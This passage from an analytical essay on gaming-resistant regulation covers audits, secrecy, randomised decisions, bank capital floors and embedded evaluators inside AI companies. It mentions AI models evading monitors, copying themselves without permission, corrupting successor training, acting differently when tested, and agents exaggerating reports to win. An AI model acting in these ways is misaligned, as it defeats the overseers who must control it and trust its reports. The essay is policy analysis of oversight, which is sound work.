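| Participants did not see the formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants saw the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula raised the error by 23%. Disclosing the robust formula instead would have limited the increase to 9.3%. In the weeks without incentives, the robust formula's error was only about 2% larger than the standard formula's.

This experiment is the best evidence that a regulator can anticipate gaming instead of waiting for it, but it was limited. Phone use predicted income and intelligence only weakly. For income alone, the robust formula's advantage could have been due to chance. The model also overestimated the disclosed standard formula's error, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. Participants had only a week, with a few dollars at stake, whereas an insurer can hire staff and spend years learning a payment formula.

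Some regulators could not run such an experiment. They could not, for example, reward randomly chosen doctors for inserting balloon pumps. Björkegren and colleagues tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people to guess how much Kenyans would change each behaviour. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, using them still substantially improved one of the two formulas tested and made the other almost no worse.

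Experiments would be easier to run on AI models than on patients. Before adopting a perplexity limit, a regulator could pay several teams to make a model's perplexity look worse, then measure how much ability the model lost. It could also pay teams to get harmful actions past a monitor. The results would go out of date quickly, and the leading developers might be better at gaming than any team a regulator could hire.

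### Audits and penalties

An audit makes gaming more expensive without changing the score. Suppose an institution gains G by gaming, and auditors catch it with probability p. If they do, it loses the gain and pays a penalty F. Gaming loses money on average if

p(G + F) > G

If an institution gains $100,000 by gaming a score and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty on top of repayment must exceed $1.9 million, or 19 times the gain, to make gaming unprofitable. If the chance is 50%, a penalty just above $100,000 is enough. If the institution only has to repay what it gained, audits can't make gaming unprofitable unless detection is certain. Medicare's audits of private insurers were close to this for a long time, because they reclaimed money only for the patients whose records they had checked.

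Very large penalties are hard to defend when honest mistakes are common. It would have been absurd, for example, to fine the Leipzig hospital 19 times the value of each mistaken dialysis claim. A regulator therefore has good reason to raise the chance of detection instead.

An institution can catch more of the false claims that matter without hiring more auditors if it checks only claims that could affect a decision, which is known as selective verification. Suppose a waiting list receives 1,000 reports, and 100 of them would move a patient near the top. If auditors check 20 of the 1,000 at random, a false claim has a 2% chance of detection, and the penalty must exceed 49 times the gain to deter lying. If they check 20 of the 100 important reports instead, the chance rises to 20%, and the penalty need only exceed four times the gain. Anagnostides and colleagues note that, in theory, even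 a few checks can be very effective. They propose random audits of heart devices, with a penalty if a board finds that a patient's condition did not justify the device.

Audits work best against falsification, which investigators can prove by comparing records, as the German auditors did. Whether a patient needed a balloon pump is a matter of judgement, and the boards that review heart exceptions approve nearly every request. A board that defers to the treating doctor so often will not deter much score-driven treatment.

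The calculation also assumes that the regulator can take back the gain. It can't take back a transplanted heart, so reviewing exceptions after the transplant is a weak check. The penalty alone would have to outweigh the benefit, and a doctor who has just saved a patient may think almost any penalty was worth it. When a benefit is irreversible, the review has to happen before the benefit is granted, even if that means a short delay.

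A developer likewise can't recall an AI model once other people have downloaded it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even a test just before release comes too late, because the company may have been using the model internally long before. During that time, a model with harmful aims could copy itself onto the company's computers without permission or corrupt the training of its successor. The high stakes also make penalties hard to rely on. If hiding a model's ability were worth $1 billion to a company and the chance of detection were 5%, deterring it would take a penalty of more than $19 billion. Inspecting the few such companies closely is more realistic.

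### Secrecy

Keeping a formula secret worked for a while in Kenya. Participants who did not see it often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction, and the standard formula stayed much more accurate than when people could read it.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) rejects secrecy as a practical solution because secrets tend to leak. Björkegren and colleagues recount a news report about a swindler who spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out how an African phone lender approved loans, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

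Secrecy therefore favours institutions with the resources to experiment. A national insurer that receives payments for millions of people could probably reconstruct a hidden formula, but a small local insurer could not. In Frankel and Kartik's model, records become misleading because gaming ability differs, so secrecy would make the score less accurate as well as less fair.

Secrecy also makes regulators less accountable. A hospital can't show that a penalty is mistaken if it doesn't know how the regulator calculated it, and outside researchers can't discover that a secret formula harms some group of patients. European data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

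For AI, a sensible compromise is to publish the rule and keep the test questions secret, as schools do with exams. Developers would then know which abilities count and what happens at each score, so they could object to a bad rule. The questions would still need replacing regularly, because developers could record them whenever the test ran on their own computers.

### Randomness

A regulator can also publish a rule that leaves part of the result to chance. In the earlier example, applicants deserve to pass if their uninflated score is at least 60, and each added point costs a tenth of the value of passing. A fixed threshold of 70 prevents mistakes but makes deserving applicants below 70 inflate their scores. If there is one applicant for each point on the scale, those applicants spend five times the value of passing in total.

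Suppose the regulator instead draws lots, and the chance of passing rises steadily from zero at a score of about 55 to 100% at about 65. Each extra point then raises the chance by slightly less than a tenth, so it isn't worth buying, and everyone reports honestly. On average, 1.25 undeserving applicants pass and 1.25 deserving ones fail. If a mistake counts as much as one unit of spending, the total loss is 2.5 instead of 5. Braverman and Garg prove that for a broad class of costs, the rule that best balances accuracy and spending gives nobody a reason to change their record.

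Once everyone is honest, the regulator could make perfect decisions with a threshold of 60, but it still has to draw lots, knowing that some of the results will be wrong. People with identical records also get different results. The law may forbid this, and the proof will be little comfort to someone who loses a place on a transplant list this way.

Another option is to give the regulator only a noisy version of each record. Braverman and Garg give examples in which this makes the regulator's decisions more accurate, because a small manipulation then raises the chance of passing by less. They think this would be easier to maintain than a lottery, since the regulator can't go back to exact records it never received. But in Ball's model, random linear scores do no better than fixed ones.

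Chance may be more acceptable when it decides which tasks count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), cited by Frankel and Kartik, found that randomising rewards for workers with several tasks can reduce gaming and improve effort. A hospital that didn't know which of two conditions would affect next year's payment would have a reason to treat both well, but it might also object that its income depended on chance.

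An AI regulator could likewise choose at random which logs to read, which training run to inspect and when to visit. The same definition of a violation would apply to every developer, but developers wouldn't know which part of their work to tidy up beforehand.

### Continuous scores in place of thresholds

On the American heart transplant waiting list, a single device can move a patient into a higher status. Anagnostides and colleagues favour a continuous score, which the United States already uses for lungs and is considering for hearts. Under such a score, a change in treatment would add some points without moving the patient up a whole tier.

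Replacing a threshold with a benefit that rises with each point weakens the incentive to game the score only if each point is worth less than it costs to obtain. In the applicant example, where a point costs 0.1, nobody will inflate their score if the benefit rises by 0.08 per point, but everyone will if it rises by 0.12, including people who were far from the old threshold. Finely graded scores can also still be falsified, as the false dialysis reports under MELD showed.

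Scarcity also brings thresholds back. If the patient with the highest score gets the only available heart, the runner-up may need just one more point. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulates a similar contest, in which AI agents report probabilities and only the highest-ranked win. Exaggerating always benefited agents that were just short of the cutoff and could cross it that way. With an added penalty proportional to the square of the error, it benefited them in 28% of cases. The penalty couldn't reduce this to zero because it is very small for small exaggerations. An agent that overstates its probability by 0.05 loses only 0.0025 and may win the whole prize.

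A single limit on AI capability would create the same problem for a developer just above it. A regulator could reduce the problem by gradually requiring more safeguards or a longer review as measured capability rises. Slightly understating a model's capability would then save the developer a little work instead of determining whether it could continue. But a gradual scale can't replace every limit, because a regulator must sometimes decide whether to allow a release at all.

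### Floors under banks' own risk models

Banks, like AI developers but unlike hospitals, gain when a score is too low. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Under the international rules known as Basel II, large banks could estimate the chance of default with their own models, and a lower estimate reduced the capital they needed.

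Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied the results in Germany in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016). German banks moved their loans to the new models in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the models with loans still under the standard rules. Default rates were about 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the models predicted. The banks also charged higher interest on loans under the models, even though they reported lower risk for them. This suggests that the banks knew these loans were riskier than they had told the regulator.

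In 2017, the Basel Committee, which sets international rules for banks, agreed on an output floor. Once countries have fully phased it in, a bank's own models can't reduce its measured risk below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the capital requirement works out to $8 billion under the standard method and $4 billion under the bank's models, the bank must hold at least $5.8 billion.

The floor limits how much a bank can gain by gaming, but a bank above the floor can still understate its risk until it reaches it. The floor also penalises banks whose loans really are safe. A bank at the floor may even prefer riskier loans, if they earn more interest and the standard method treats them the same as safer ones. The evidence that banks understated risk is much stronger than the evidence that the floor will help.

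A regulator could set a similar floor for AI by predicting a model's ability from the computing power used to train it, and treating the model as nearly that capable whatever perplexity the developer reported. Developers would then struggle to pass off a model that was expensive to train as a weak one. But they keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so the regulator would have to update its prediction often, and it would depend on developers for much of the information.

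### Evaluators inside AI companies

The most thorough remedy is to have someone outside the institution do the measuring. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have.

Anthropic began with the nonprofit METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its risk assessments, and evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

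METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

That is a legitimate reason, and publishing the details might well have been harmful. But readers can't check conclusions when they can't see most of the evidence. METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that, except where noted, the companies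 had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. This difference doesn't prove that Anthropic has become more secretive, because the earlier report was about the risk that AI agents inside the companies would misbehave, a subject less useful to competitors.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them or their successors. Apollo can also explain publicly how its work was limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how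 well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found access in the pilot much more restricted than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

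A more basic objection is that the companies can end these arrangements. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the criticism of METR's independence does not show that its findings are wrong. But the point about authority is hard to answer, since an evaluator that needs the company's permission to return next year has a reason to avoid displeasing it. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners are there because the law requires it.

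Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. A law could address part of this by guaranteeing evaluators access and requiring that their unredacted report go to a regulator bound to keep it confidential. Someone outside the company would then see all the evidence, while the company's trade secrets stayed private.

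Embedded evaluators could make several kinds of gaming much harder. They could compute a model's perplexity themselves on text they choose, read the training code for signs of manipulation, and check whether a monitor covers all the activity it should. They could not be sure that a model behaves the same way when it detects that it is being tested as when it does not, though access to its earlier versions and everyday use would help.

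### Which designs work against which kinds of gaming

In the table, "field" marks judgements based on what people or institutions did, and "theory" marks those based on models or reasoning. The field evidence comes from medicine and the Kenyan experiment, not from AI developers.

| Design | Falsification | Score-driven treatment | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less weight on inputs the institution controls | Helps if other inputs are harder to falsify (theory) | Helps (field) | Little effect (theory) |
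| Weights based on measured manipulation costs | Helps if the regulator can measure willingness to lie (theory) | Helps (field) | Little effect (theory) |
| Audits with penalties | Detect it (field) and deter it if penalties are large enough (theory) | Little help when doctors can justify the treatment (field) | Help if auditors can see the missing cases (theory) |
| Secrecy | Helps until the rule leaks (theory) | Helps for at least a few weeks (field) | Helps until the rule leaks (theory) |
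| Random decisions | Reduce the reward (theory) | Reduce the reward (theory) | Reduce the reward (theory) |
| Continuous scores | Leave it possible (field) | Remove the jump at a threshold (theory) | Little effect (theory) |
| Floor under self-computed scores | Limits the gain (theory) | Limits the gain if the standard measure ignores the treatment (theory) | Fails if the case is missing from both measures (theory) |
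| Independent measurement | Helps (field) | Little help unless the evaluator also judges need (theory) | Helps if the evaluator can follow excluded cases (field) |
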